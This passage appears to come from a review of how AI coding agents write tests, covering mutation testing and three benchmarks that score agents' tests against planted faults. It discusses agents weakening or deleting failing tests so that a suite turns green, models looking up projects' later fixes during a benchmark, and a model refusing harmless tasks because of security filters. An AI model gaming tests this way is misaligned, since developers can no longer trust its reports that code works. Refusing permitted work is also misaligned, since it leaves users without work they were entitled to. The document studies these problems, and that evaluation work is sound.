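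This study is observational too, and it has no comparison group of human developers, so it can't show that agents write weaker assertions than people do. The categories also don't show which tests detect a bug. T1 and T3 both count as strong because they compare values, but T1 cannot detect the `discount` bug and T3 passes only if the bug is present. A test that only calls `kernS` counts as weak, but it would detect the SymPy bug because the buggy version crashes.

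Banik and colleagues suggest that projects automatically flag new test files that have no assertions. This would catch the emptiest tests, but an agent could avoid the flag by adding T1. It would also miss checks that agents never put in a test file. Xu and Wu cite evidence that agents' checks during a repair are more often print statements than assertions.

### What a green test suite rewards

Suppose an agent's repair of `discount` has left the bug in place, and its new test T2 fails. The agent can find and fix the mistake in the program, or it can change the test's expected value from 90 to 100, which turns T2 into T3. Either change makes all the tests pass. An agent can get a passing suite sooner by writing only T1 and T4, which don't test orders of exactly 100.

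If the agent sees only whether the test suite passes, it gets no signal about whether a passing test could have failed, so it has no reason to improve that test. A failing test always means more work, which gives the agent a reason to weaken or delete it.

Many automatic test generators keep a test only if it passes on the current code. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured which tests this rule keeps and discards when the current code is faulty. They planted faults in 145 pull requests from the large Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and kept only the faults that each project's own tests missed. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the old code and the faulty new code, and up to six turns to write a test that covered the changed lines and passed.

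Charoosaei and colleagues also kept tests that still failed after the last turn, so that they could count the ones that had found the fault:

| Result | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on the faulty code, passes on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on the faulty code, fails on the correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

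The usual rule would discard every test in the first row, because those tests fail on the code given to the generator. Of the tests it would keep, 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas record the planted fault as correct behaviour. The rest pass on both versions.

In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error. The generated test asserted that the call raises an error. Of the tests that recorded a fault as correct, between 37% and 57% expected an error.

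Such tests can last a long time. Charoosaei and colleagues carried the faults and tests forward through later pull requests, and at the end 83% to 91% of the tests still passed only on the faulty code. When a developer repairs one of these faults, the test will fail, and someone will have to work out whether the test or the repair is wrong.

The correct behaviour is known because the faults were planted. But the experiment has no group in which the model could submit a failing test, so it can't show how many bad tests the pressure to pass caused. Some tests also passed on both the buggy and the fixed code for a simpler reason. The model aimed at the lines the pull request had changed, while the fault could be elsewhere in the same function or in another method of the same class.

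Some experimental evidence suggests that agents write such tests partly because they don't see how the tests run on the buggy code. In Xu and Wu's feedback trial, some agents received the results of replaying their checks on the buggy version, while others received only a general reminder to reconsider their evidence. Runs that ended without any check that could tell buggy code from fixed code were 7.8 percentage points less common with the replay results than with the reminder (95% interval 2.7 to 12.9). With a second model, gpt-5.6-terra, the replay results had no detectable benefit over the reminder.

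Training may create a similar incentive. Banik and colleagues suggest that models learn to write code that looks like tests, with the right files, imports and function names, because their training rewards plausible code more than reasoning about correct output. They have no data on training to support this explanation.

### Writing the test before reading the code

If faulty code leads to faulty expected values, one remedy is to have the model write tests without seeing the code. Konstantinou and colleagues had models write tests either in the same conversation in which they had supposedly just produced the wrong solution, or in a new conversation that contained only the task description. In the new conversation, the share of faults detected rose from about 14% to 25%, and every model improved, by between 7.9 and 17.7 percentage points.

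Changing the prompt worked less well than withholding the code. Konstantinou and colleagues let models see the code but had them summarize it first, reason step by step, or verify their tests afterwards. On average, the resulting tests had a fault detection rate 13 to 16 points lower than tests written from the description alone.

The remedy also worked with poor descriptions. On one set of exercises, Konstantinou and colleagues made the descriptions vaguer, removed details from them or changed their formatting. Tests written from these descriptions still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written from the original descriptions and the code.

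Withholding the faulty code helped less in the older study, by Huang and colleagues. Averaged over three sets of exercises, models detected 69% of the faults from the description alone and 63% when they also saw the faulty code. Konstantinou and colleagues kept the hardest fault for each task, which may explain both their lower detection rates and their larger gap.

Neither experiment reproduces a repair in a large project, where an agent has to read the code to learn which function to call and how. The agent could still write down the input and expected result from the bug report before reading the code, though neither study tested this. For `discount`, the report is enough to show that an order of exactly 100 should cost 90.

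Writing the test before the repair doesn't keep the agent from seeing faulty code either, because the buggy version already exists. Running the test on the buggy version reveals an expected value that the agent copied from that version, as in T3, but not one that it copied from a wrong repair, as in T5.

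## Mutation testing: checking a test against planted faults

Running a test on the buggy and fixed versions checks it against only the one mistake the developers made. T2, which expects `discount(100)` to be 90, fails on the buggy version and passes on the fixed one, but it also passes on the wrong patch `total >= 99`. A project's history rarely contains another bug in the same few lines, so there is usually no second faulty version to try.

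Mutation testing creates more faulty versions by planting small faults in correct code, one at a time. A tool runs the tests on each faulty copy, called a mutant. A test that fails on a mutant kills it. If every test passes, the mutant survives, and the tests would probably miss the same mistake in real code.

### The procedure and the score

1. Start from code on which every test passes.
2. Make mutants with mutation operators, which are rules for small edits, such as replacing `+` with `-` or deleting a statement.
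3. Run the tests on each mutant and count it as killed if at least one test fails.
4. Set aside the equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original, so that no test can kill them.
5. Divide the number of killed mutants by the number of non-equivalent mutants.

*Cloud-Based Distributed Mutation Analysis* (2016) gives the reason for the first step. If a test already fails on the original code, nobody can tell whether its failure on a mutant comes from the planted fault. *Sentinel* (2021) defines the mutation score of a set of tests *T* on a set of mutants *M* as

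MS(*T*, *M*) = DM(*T*, *M*) / (|*M*| − EM(*M*)),

where DM(*T*, *M*) is the number of mutants that the tests kill, |*M*| is the number of mutants and EM(*M*) is the number of equivalent ones.

### Four mutants of `discount`

The fixed version of `discount` returns `total * 0.9` if `total >= 100`, and `total` otherwise. Here are four mutants of it, with the results of three of the earlier tests:

| Mutant | Change | T1: `discount(50)` is 50 | T2: `discount(100)` is 90 | T4: `discount(99.5)` is 99.5 |
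|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | `>=` becomes `>` | pass | fail | pass |
| M2 | `0.9` becomes `0.8` | pass | fail | pass |
| M3 | `100` becomes `99` | pass | pass | fail |
| M4 | `total >= 100` becomes `100 <= total` | pass | pass | pass |

M1 restores the original bug. M4 reorders the fixed code without changing its behavior, so it is equivalent and is excluded from the score. T1 alone kills none of the other three and scores 0%. T1 and T2 together kill two of them and score 67%. Adding T4 kills the last one and raises the score to 100%.

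T4 gets no credit in a replay, because it passes on both versions, but here it is the only test that kills M3.

T3 expects `discount(100)` to be 100, so it fails on the fixed code and must be excluded. A script that skipped the first step would count T3 as killing M2, M3 and even M4, which no valid test can kill, and as missing only M1, the actual bug.

The score also depends on the starting code being right. Suppose no reference fix exists, so somebody mutates the agent's wrong patch, `total >= 99`. One mutant changes 99 to 100, which makes the program correct. T5 expects a discount at 99.5, so it passes on the wrong patch and kills this mutant. This raises T5's score even though T5 has rejected the correct program.

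### Coverage and detection

T1 executes the comparison that M1 and M3 change, but kills neither of them. Even tests with full coverage can miss faults. If we add an eighth test, T8, which asserts that `discount(200)` is less than 200, T1 and T8 together run every line of the function and both outcomes of the comparison. But for an order of 200, M1 and M3 return 180, as the fixed code does, and M2 returns 160, which is also less than 200. All three mutants survive, so the mutation score is 0% despite 100% coverage.

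*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that tests written by a language model for one small Java program covered 100% of its lines and branches but had a mutation score of 4%.

They also show how a model can miss a mutant in a function that checks dates. A tool changed `day < 1` to `day <= 1`, so the function wrongly rejected the first day of some months. The model, Llama 3.3, tended to test obviously invalid days, such as 0, and days well inside the valid range. Those tests give the same result on the original and the mutant. Only a test that uses the first day of an affected month, such as 1 April, gives different results.

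Weak assertions also leave covered code unchecked. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes a function that creates a buffer, copies data into it and returns it. The tests call the function but never check the buffer's contents. Coverage marks the copying line as tested, but a mutant without that line still passes the tests, which reveals the missing check.

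The difference is large in industrial code too. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025) generated 571 tests that each killed a mutant Meta's existing tests had missed. Of these, 277 added no line coverage, so a tool that kept only tests that raised coverage would have discarded them.

### Whether mutants stand in for real bugs

Killing mutants is useful only if the tests that kill them also catch the mistakes that programmers and agents make. The original argument that they do rests on the coupling effect, described by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, which is that tests that find simple errors often find much more complicated ones. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, by Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, adds the assumption that when a competent programmer who understands the task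 writes a wrong program, it will be close to a right one. If both assumptions hold, tests that detect every small edit should detect most real bugs.

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) checked this on 357 real bugs from five Java programs, using 230,000 mutants. For each bug, it compared the developers' test suite with and without one test that detected the bug. If the mutants represent the bug, that test should also kill a mutant that the rest of the suite misses, and it did for 73% of the bugs.

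However, the link between a bug and its mutants was weak. When the extra test did not increase coverage, it killed only two more mutants on average. A suite can therefore start detecting a real bug while its mutation score barely changes.

Just and colleagues examined the 95 bugs that had no matching mutant. Better operators could have represented 32 of them, such as a call to `indexOf` where the programmer needed `lastIndexOf`. They found no suitable operator for the other 63. In 37 cases the algorithm was wrong, and the developers had to modify or rewrite it. Another bug checked whether either of two numbers was zero by testing whether `u * v` was zero, but the product of two very large numbers can overflow to zero.

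In a second experiment, Just and colleagues generated thousands of test suites automatically and compared those that detected a bug with those that did not. They counted only mutants in code that both suites covered. For 182 of 194 bugs, the suites that detected the bug had significantly higher mutation scores. In four of the five programs, mutation score also correlated more strongly than coverage with detecting real bugs.

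But this comparison did not hold the number of tests constant. A suite with more tests will usually kill more mutants and find more bugs, even if each test is no better. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) therefore compared suites of equal size, using 231 bugs in Java programs and 68 in C programs. The correlation between mutation score and bug detection was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 when suite size varied. It fell to about 0.05 to 0.20 when size was fixed.

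A high mutation score can still be useful despite the weak correlation. For each suite size, Papadakis and colleagues compared the 10% of suites with the highest mutation scores with suites of that size in general. For 138 of the Java bugs and 59 of the C bugs, the top suites were significantly more likely to detect the bug, by an average of 11 percentage points in Java and 46 in C. For the remaining bugs, mostly in Java, there was no significant gain.

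Most mutants have little to do with any particular bug, which helps explain how both results can be true. Papadakis and colleagues measured the overlap between the tests that failed on a mutant and the tests that failed on the real bug. For half of the bugs, at least one mutant had a similarity of 0.9 or more out of 1, but only about 1% of all mutants had a similarity above 0.5. The mutation score averages over all mutants, so the few relevant ones have little influence on it. Fixing the test suite size also leaves less variation in the scores, which can weaken a correlation by itself.

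If one agent submits forty tests and another submits four, a higher mutation score for the first agent may reflect only the number of tests. Reporting the number of tests next to the score makes the comparison fairer. A score of 80% doesn't mean the tests will catch 80% of future bugs.

None of these experiments used bugs that agents had introduced. The assumption about competent programmers may fit agents less well, because an agent can write a patch that handles only the example in the bug report. Such a patch may add a whole branch, which an operator that changes one symbol would never produce.

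### Equivalent mutants

M4 is easy to recognize as equivalent, but no method can decide for every program whether a mutant is equivalent. According to *Sentinel*, people usually calculate the score as if no mutants were equivalent. Wang, Xu and colleagues do this, dividing by the total number of mutants. For `discount`, the full set of tests would then score 3/4, or 75%, and no further test could raise the score.

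The error matters when a project requires a minimum score. Suppose a tool makes 20 mutants, 3 of them equivalent, and the tests kill 12. The score is 71% without the equivalent mutants and 60% with them. The error matters less when comparing two suites on the same mutants, because neither suite can kill the equivalent ones and the order of the two scores stays the same.

Typically, 10% to 15% of the mutants that rule-based tools produce are equivalent, according to figures that Foster and colleagues cite. The share was higher for their own mutants, which the language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote. Of the 9,095 that compiled and passed the existing tests, 25% had code identical to the original. The team checked 381 mutants by hand, and 93 of them differed only by a misleading comment. In one, the model had written a comment that the code now skipped a check, but had not changed the code.

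Foster and colleagues asked the same model to identify equivalent mutants. When it labelled a mutant equivalent or was unsure, the mutant was equivalent 79% of the time, but these mutants included only 47% of all the equivalent ones. First removing the added comments and discarding identical copies raised these figures to 95% and 96%. They don't take this as evidence that the model is good at judging equivalence, because most of the mutants were either obviously different from the original code or obviously the same.

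Some mutants are not equivalent but still aren't worth killing. Changing the initial capacity of a Java list from 64 to 16 affects how the program uses memory, but not its results. A test for that number would break whenever somebody changed it to tune the program. Google's developers at first gave an "unproductive" rating to 85% of the mutants they saw, a category that covers both trivially equivalent mutants and mutants like this one.

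### Mutants from rules and from language models

Rule-based tools apply the same operators everywhere, so their mutants are repeatable and take little compute to generate. A language model can instead use the code and any existing tests to plant a fault that the tests are likely to miss. For a suite that contains only T1 and T2, it might write M3, because no test uses an amount between 50 and 100.

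In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to show a model the tests before it plants a fault. They used 542 small Python problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval (an average of 7.7 tests per problem) and MBPP (an average of 3). The model received a problem, its correct solution and, in half of the conditions, the tests. It had one attempt to write a subtle fault that would pass the tests. The researchers counted a mutant as a verified fault if it passed the original tests and failed at least one test in a much larger hidden set.

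| Source of the mutants | Verified faults, HumanEval | Verified faults, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the tests | 87.8% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| mutmut, a rule-based tool | 4.4% | 5.7% |

These results are for the best model. GPT 4.1 Mini reached only 31.7% on HumanEval when given the tests. Models that weren't given the tests mostly wrote faults that those tests already caught.

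The percentages exaggerate the gap between the model and mutmut, because mutmut makes many mutants per problem and the model makes one. In total, mutmut produced 126 verified faults on HumanEval and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 144. The model's advantage is that it wastes fewer attempts. On HumanEval, GPT 5.1 Codex Mini took an average of 36.6 seconds per verified fault and mutmut took 54.0 seconds, although the model also costs money to use.

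Letting the model run its mutants made up for much of the information it lacked when the tests were not in its prompt. With feedback on the results and up to two more attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced verified faults for 83.5% of the HumanEval problems without the tests and 98.2% with them.

One researcher manually reviewed the 65 mutants from Gemini 3.1 Pro that escaped even the hidden tests and found that only 9 were equivalent, 49 were real faults, and 7 depended on behaviour that the problem did not specify. The very high rates may not carry over to large projects, where functions depend on other files and a mature test suite is harder to evade.

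Mutants of this kind are good for finding gaps in tests but poorly suited to comparing agents. Kiele and colleagues asked for faults that the existing tests would miss, so those tests should score close to zero on them, however good they are. Scores would not be comparable if each agent's tests faced mutants designed to evade them, so a fair comparison needs one set of mutants that does not depend on any agent's tests.

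Other researchers have tried to make mutants resemble real bugs. In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) built SMART, a tool that looks up similar cases in a collection of 130,000 real bugs and gives them to a language model as examples. They also trained models on mutants that matched real bugs. They tested SMART on 1,991 other bugs in Java programs, checking whether the tests that revealed each bug also killed the mutants. By this measure, SMART's mutants represented 92.6% of the bugs, compared with 57.9% and 32.0% for two earlier model-based tools.

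That 92.6% can't be compared with the 73% from Just and colleagues, who counted only mutants that the rest of the test suite had missed. SMART's comparison also didn't include a rule-based tool. *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which GPT-4's mutants improved the detection of real bugs by nearly 30% over the best rule-based tool. About one in ten of SMART's mutants still did not compile.

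Chang and colleagues use mutants to improve tests as well as to score them. Over several rounds, one agent writes mutants that the current tests miss, and another writes tests to catch them. On real Java bugs, the resulting tests had a detection rate 8.56% higher than that of the best earlier method that used a language model. The method treats the code it starts from as correct, so it has the same weakness as any mutation score calculated on a wrong patch.

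### Running cost and changed lines

The basic procedure runs the test suite once for every mutant. If the suite takes 30 seconds and the tool makes 200 mutants, this takes 100 minutes. Google's codebase had about two billion lines in 2021, so mutating all of it was infeasible.

Petrović and colleagues describe how Google made mutation testing practical by running it during code review. When a developer submits a change, the system mutates only added or edited lines that at least one test executes. It makes at most one mutant per line and runs only the tests that cover that line. It also skips code such as logging statements, where developers had rarely found mutants useful. As Google added such rules over six years, the share of mutants that developers considered productive rose from 15% to 89%.

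Restricting mutants to changed lines suits an agent's repair because the agent's tests most need to detect faults in those lines. For `discount`, the fix changed only the comparison, so a tool would make M1 and M3 but not M2. However, if the repair breaks a function that it did not edit, mutants of the edited lines won't show whether the tests would detect the break.

The limit of one mutant per line is riskier when judging a single repair. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021), another study of Google's data, found that if tests kill one mutant on a line, they will most likely kill the others too. T2 is an exception, since it kills M1 but misses M3 on the same line. Its score would be 100% with only M1 and 0% with only M3. A repair usually changes few lines, so making several mutants of each line takes little extra work.

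The mutation operators also determine which faults a system can plant. Google's five mutation operators replace arithmetic, logical and relational operators, insert operators such as "not", and delete statements. None of them changes a number, so Google's system would never create M2 or M3.

### Use at Google and Meta

During review, Google shows the author and the reviewers individual surviving mutants next to the code. It does not give developers a mutation score, because they can't work out from a percentage which test to write. A reviewer can ask the author to deal with a mutant, and anyone can mark one as not useful. By 2021, more than 24,000 developers on over 1,000 projects had used the system.

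Petrović and colleagues used data on almost 15 million mutants to study whether mutation testing changes developers' habits. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more test code they later changed along with that file, and the fewer new mutants survived. Testing did not increase in this way for files where developers saw only coverage results. Projects chose whether to use mutation testing, so part of the difference may come from teams that already cared more about tests.

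The same study looked at past fixes of high-priority bugs. If the system had run on the changes that introduced those bugs, it would have reported mutants that survived the existing tests but were later killed by the tests written for the fixes. A developer who had written tests for those mutants might have caught the bugs before release.

Meta's system, ACH, uses mutants to generate tests for a particular kind of problem, which was privacy in the late-2024 trial that Foster and colleagues describe. A model read about a past privacy bug and planted a similar one in another part of the code. If the existing tests missed it, the model wrote a test that passed on the original code and failed on the mutant. Such a test proves that the two behave differently. Engineers reviewed only these tests, so equivalent mutants used computing time but never reached a reviewer.

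The system produced the 571 tests from 10,795 classes. Engineers at WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 tests and accepted 73% of them, although they judged only 36% to be possibly or definitely related to privacy. They often accepted the others because those tests covered a tricky case or untested code. The acceptance rate was 90% at Messenger and 56% at WhatsApp, which Foster and colleagues attribute to differences in team culture.

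## How agents' tests fare against planted faults

Three benchmarks published in 2026 run agents' tests on code with planted faults. SWE Atlas removes the whole body of the function being tested, SWE-Mutation plants mistakes in the developers' fix for a bug, and TestSuiteBench breaks one requirement of an application at a time. Agents' tests miss many faults on all three. On TestSuiteBench, the best agent detected 55.5% of the faults.

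### SWE Atlas: removing the function

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 90 test-writing tasks in real software projects. The benchmark, which Scale AI completed in May, also has tasks on refactoring and answering questions about code. In the test-writing tasks, the program already works but lacks tests for some behaviour. One task, from the load-testing tool k6, requires four tests, including one that checks that when one simulated user becomes slow, the others take over more of the work.

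The agent finds the relevant code, writes the tests, runs them with a script that comes with the task and submits a manifest, which is a list of the tests it added or changed. The submission has to pass three checks:

1. **Manifest.** A language model confirms that the list is accurate.
2. **Mutation.** The listed tests pass on the working code and fail after a stub has replaced the code under test.
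3. **Rubric.** A language model confirms that the tests cover every case that the task's human author marked as required.

The mutation check runs only the tests listed in the manifest, so without the first check an agent could leave its weak tests off the list. According to Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* leaderboard page, every listed test must fail on the stub, and if even one passes, the whole submission fails.

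The task's author writes the stub by hand. It either raises a "not implemented" error or returns a fixed value, such as `true`. Raghavendra and colleagues call the check "a coarse necessary signal". A test that passes without the function cannot be checking what the function does, but a test that fails without it may still miss smaller faults. Here is how four of the earlier tests of `discount` would do against three possible stubs and the original bug:

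| Test | Stub raises an error | Stub returns 0 | Stub returns `total` | Original bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: `discount(50)` is 50 | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| T2: `discount(100)` is 90 | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| T4: `discount(99.5)` is 99.5 | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| T8: `discount(200)` is less than 200 | fail | pass | fail | pass |

T1 detects two of the three stubs but can't detect the bug. The stub that raises an error is the easiest to detect, because almost any test that calls the function fails. As with the stubs for `qualifies`, the result depends partly on what the stub returns.

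### A test that passes without the function

One task comes from paperless-ngx, a document manager. Its function `handle_mail_rule` applies a user's rule to the messages in a mailbox, for instance by marking them as read, deleting them or moving them to another folder. The stub replaced the whole function with `return 0`.

GPT-5.4 wrote a test with messages that had already been read, so a working function had nothing to do. The test made three assertions, and all of them hold on the stub:

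- The function returned 0. The stub always returns 0.
- A call counter was still at 0. The stub makes no calls.
- The mailbox still contained two messages. The stub removes none.

The reference tests use cases where the function must change something. Marking unread messages as read raises the call counter from 0 to 2, and deleting messages shrinks the mailbox from three messages to one. The stub changes nothing, so these tests fail on it.

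Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4's tests cannot distinguish a working implementation from a broken one. This is true for this stub, but the test could still catch a smaller fault. For example, if the function wrongly deleted messages that had already been read, the mailbox would no longer contain two messages and the test would fail.

The mutation check also discourages tests that only check that nothing changed, because they pass on a stub that does nothing. Yet the benchmark otherwise favors such tests, and Raghavendra and colleagues criticize agents for rarely testing what a function should not do and what should stay unchanged. An agent can satisfy both demands by putting a read and an unread message in the same mailbox and asserting that only the unread one changes.

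### Mutation pass rates and overall scores

Raghavendra and colleagues ran eight models in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal coding agent that can only run shell commands. In their chart, the models' pass rates were between 45% and 80% on the mutation check and about 10 to 15 points lower on the required rubric items. Overall scores, which require passing all three checks, ranged from 18.6% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

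By these figures, more submissions failed the rubric by missing a required case than failed the mutation check by passing on the stub. Siegel (2026), in *SWE Atlas is Complete*, nevertheless names weak assertions, which recur among the submissions that failed the mutation check, as the biggest failure in test writing.

Siegel also reports that models that write more tests fail the mutation check more often, and interprets this as a sign that they write many tests rather than precise ones. The scoring rule alone could produce that pattern. If every test had a 3% chance of passing on the stub, a submission with 10 tests would have a 26% chance of failing the check and one with 30 tests would have a 60% chance, even though the individual tests were equally good.

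Newer models have much higher overall scores. GPT-5.4 in Codex had the best one in May, at 44.4%, and Scale Labs now lists several above it:

| Agent and model | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 62.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | 55.6% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 50.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.6% |
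| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.9% |

Each score has a margin of error of five to six points. A submission has to pass the mutation check to count, so Claude Fable 5.1 must have passed it in at least 67% of its attempts, though the scores are not themselves mutation pass rates. Claude Fable 5's score is lower than it might have been because security filters made the model refuse some harmless tasks, and Scale Labs scored each refusal as a failure.

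Scale Labs changed the dataset in July after noticing that models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were looking up the projects' later fixes, so the scores from May might not be strictly comparable with the newer ones. Copying does not seem to explain the earlier results, because in passing submissions from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the agents' tests shared only about 10% of their added lines with the reference tests.

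The top models still differ in how well they write tests, but they score nearly the same on repair benchmarks. On one such benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro V2, Scale Labs reports a score of 99.4% for Claude Opus 5, with the next two models within half a point.

### SWE-Mutation: mistakes in the developers' fix

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Mutation*, built 2,636 mutants for 800 repair tasks. Of these tasks, 500 are the vetted SWE-bench issues, all in Python, and 300 come from projects in nine other languages. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 made the mutants from the code with the reference fix:

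1. It located the files that the fix had changed and traced which parts of them the developers' fail-to-pass tests execute.
2. It introduced a mistake there, such as a boundary that is off by one, a changed default value or an object that keeps old data after a reset.
3. It discarded or revised any mutant that did not compile, or that passed all of the developers' fail-to-pass tests.
4. It ran ten generated test suites on the remaining mutants and kept the half that evaded the most suites, provided that more than three suites had missed them.

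Each mutant is a plausible wrong version of the repair. One comes from Babel, a JavaScript compiler. Babel's parser enters a special state when it reads a function's parameters, and in some cases it failed to leave that state, so it rejected valid code further on. The developers' fix makes the parser leave the state every time, while the mutant makes it leave only if the parameters are complex, as they were in the bug report.

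Qwen3-Coder's test reused the example from the bug report and passed when run on the mutant. A Claude model's test used a function with no parameters, which the mutant handles wrongly, so the test correctly failed. T2 has the same weakness as Qwen3-Coder's test because it uses only the bug report's example.

Some mutants are less clearly mistakes. One type changes only the wording of an error message, for example from "Resource not found" to "The requested item does not exist". The developers' tests may require the original wording, but an agent has little reason to check it unless the bug report mentions it, so missing this type of mutant is a minor flaw.

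### Reproduction rate and detection rate

The benchmark has two tasks. In test generation, the agent gets the buggy code and a description of the problem and has to fill in emptied test files. In test repair, it gets an existing suite that misses the bug and has to improve it. Sun and colleagues score both tasks with two rates.

The verified reproduction rate is the share of tasks in which the agent's suite fails on the buggy version and passes on the fixed one. The relative detection rate is the share of mutants that the agent's tests detect, leaving out those that the existing tests already detected:

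RDR = Σ |*G*ᵢ ∖ *B*ᵢ| / Σ |*M*ᵢ ∖ *B*ᵢ|

For task *i*, *M*ᵢ is the set of mutants, *B*ᵢ is the set that the existing tests detect and *G*ᵢ is the set that the agent's tests detect. The symbol ∖ removes the members of the second set from the first. Suppose the existing tests detect one of a task's four mutants, and the agent's tests detect that one and two others. A second task has three mutants, and neither suite detects any. The rate across both tasks is (2 + 0) / (3 + 3), or 33%. In test generation there are no existing tests, so the rate is the share of all mutants that the agent's tests detect.

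These are the results for test generation in Python:

| Model | Bugs reproduced, mini-SWE-agent | Mutants detected, mini-SWE-agent | Bugs reproduced, Claude Code | Mutants detected, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.8% | 63.7% | 40.4% | 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20.6% | 37.5% | 28.8% | 38.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | 15.2% | 39.8% | 25.4% | 42.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 14.6% | 42.6% | 19.2% | 45.1% |
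| Qwen3-Coder | 12.4% | 33.3% | 26.8% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10.2% | 36.2% | 20.4% | 39.1% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 8.0% | 25.6% | 19.2% | 28.7% |

Switching to Claude Code raised every model's reproduction rate by 5 to 14 points. The detection rate rose by 8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but by about 3 points or less for the others. Sun and colleagues attribute the higher reproduction rates partly to Claude Code's editing tools, because models often broke the indentation of long test files when editing them with shell commands.

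Test repair was easier, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code reproducing 59.2% of the bugs and detecting 81.2% of the mutants. Scores were lower outside Python. In mini-SWE-agent, the same model's detection rate for test repair was 79.3% in Python and averaged 58.3% in the other languages.

All seven models date from 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to what agents can do now. On SWE Atlas, the best test-writing score rose by more than 20 points in about half a year.

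A more basic problem is that the detection rate, as Sun and colleagues define it, does not require the agent's tests to pass on the fixed code, which is the first check in mutation testing. A suite containing only `assert False` would fail on every mutant and so score 100%.

In mini-SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5's tests reproduced the bug in 29.8% of tasks but detected 63.7% of the mutants. If the mutants are spread evenly over the tasks, more than half of the detections came from suites that passed on the buggy version or failed on the fixed one. A suite that misses the original bug can still detect a mutant properly, but one that fails on the fixed code should get no credit for detecting mutants.

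### Why detection fell from 71% to 40%

Sun and colleagues also ran the models' tests on two simpler kinds of mutant. The rule-based tool cosmic-ray made one kind by randomly editing the files that the fix had changed. A Claude model wrote the other from a few examples, without exploring the project. Averaged over the seven models, the tests detected 71.04% of the rule-based mutants, 55% of those written from examples and 39.81% of the agent's mutants.

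The fourth step above lowers the score by design, because it keeps just the mutants that generated tests had missed. Only the agent's mutants went through this step, so their score could fall even if they were no more realistic, though Sun and colleagues take the fall as evidence that they are. Suppose tests detect the easy half of a set of mutants 80% of the time and the hard half 30% of the time, for an average of 55%. Keeping only the hard half lowers the average to 30% without making any mutant more realistic.

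The comparison doesn't include agent-written mutants from before the selection, so it can't show how much of the 31-point fall comes from the selection. When Sun and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 or Qwen3-Coder write the mutants instead of Claude, no model's detection rate on test repair changed by more than 1.5 points.

There is some direct evidence that the agent's mutants are realistic. In a sample of 100 mutants from each method, 70% of the agent's mutants failed at least one of the tests that had exposed the real bug, compared with 39% of the rule-based ones. The agent's higher rate is also partly by design, since the third step rejects mutants that pass all of those tests.

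The harder mutants separate the models better. Six of the seven models scored between 72% and 76% on the rule-based mutants, but the same six ranged from 33% to 64% on the agent's mutants.

### TestSuiteBench: breaking one requirement

In *TestSuiteBench*, published in October by some of the researchers behind SWT-Bench, the agent gets a written specification of a command-line application and has to write a complete test suite without ever seeing the program. The 165 applications include the database SQLite and the search tool ripgrep. The median specification has about 5,600 words in 23 sections. The agent learns from the prompt that mutation testing will follow.

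Each application also has a reference program and a reference test suite, which a coding agent wrote from the project's own tests and the program's behaviour. The researchers used that suite to make an average of 74 mutants per application:

1. For each section of the specification, they picked six reference tests of behaviour described there.
2. For each of those tests, a coding agent changed the reference program so that it broke the requirement and the test failed.
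3. They kept the best three mutants per section, and an agent revised them so that as few other tests as possible failed.
4. They dropped any mutant that its intended test missed or that more than 20% of the other tests detected.

For 73% of the mutants, exactly one reference test detects the fault. A test that only checks whether the program runs will miss most of them. In the code-search tool ast-grep, for example, the `run` command has to accept several paths, and one mutant ignores the second path. Claude Opus 5 tested the command with two files and detected the fault, while GPT-5.6 Sol used only one file and missed it.

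A mutant this narrow could be unrealistic if it failed only on the exact input in one reference test. The researchers therefore told the agent to change the program's logic, and they removed mutants that depended on specific values copied from a test.

### Valid tests that miss faults

The evaluation first runs the agent's tests three times on the reference program and removes every test that fails or gives inconsistent results. The validity rate is the share of tests that pass on the reference program. Only these valid tests count towards the mutation score, so a test like `assert False` can't raise it. The reference suite detects every mutant, so a score of 100% is possible.

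In a separate task, the same agents wrote the applications from the specifications, and the researchers ran the reference tests on the results.

| Model | Mutation score | Valid tests | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
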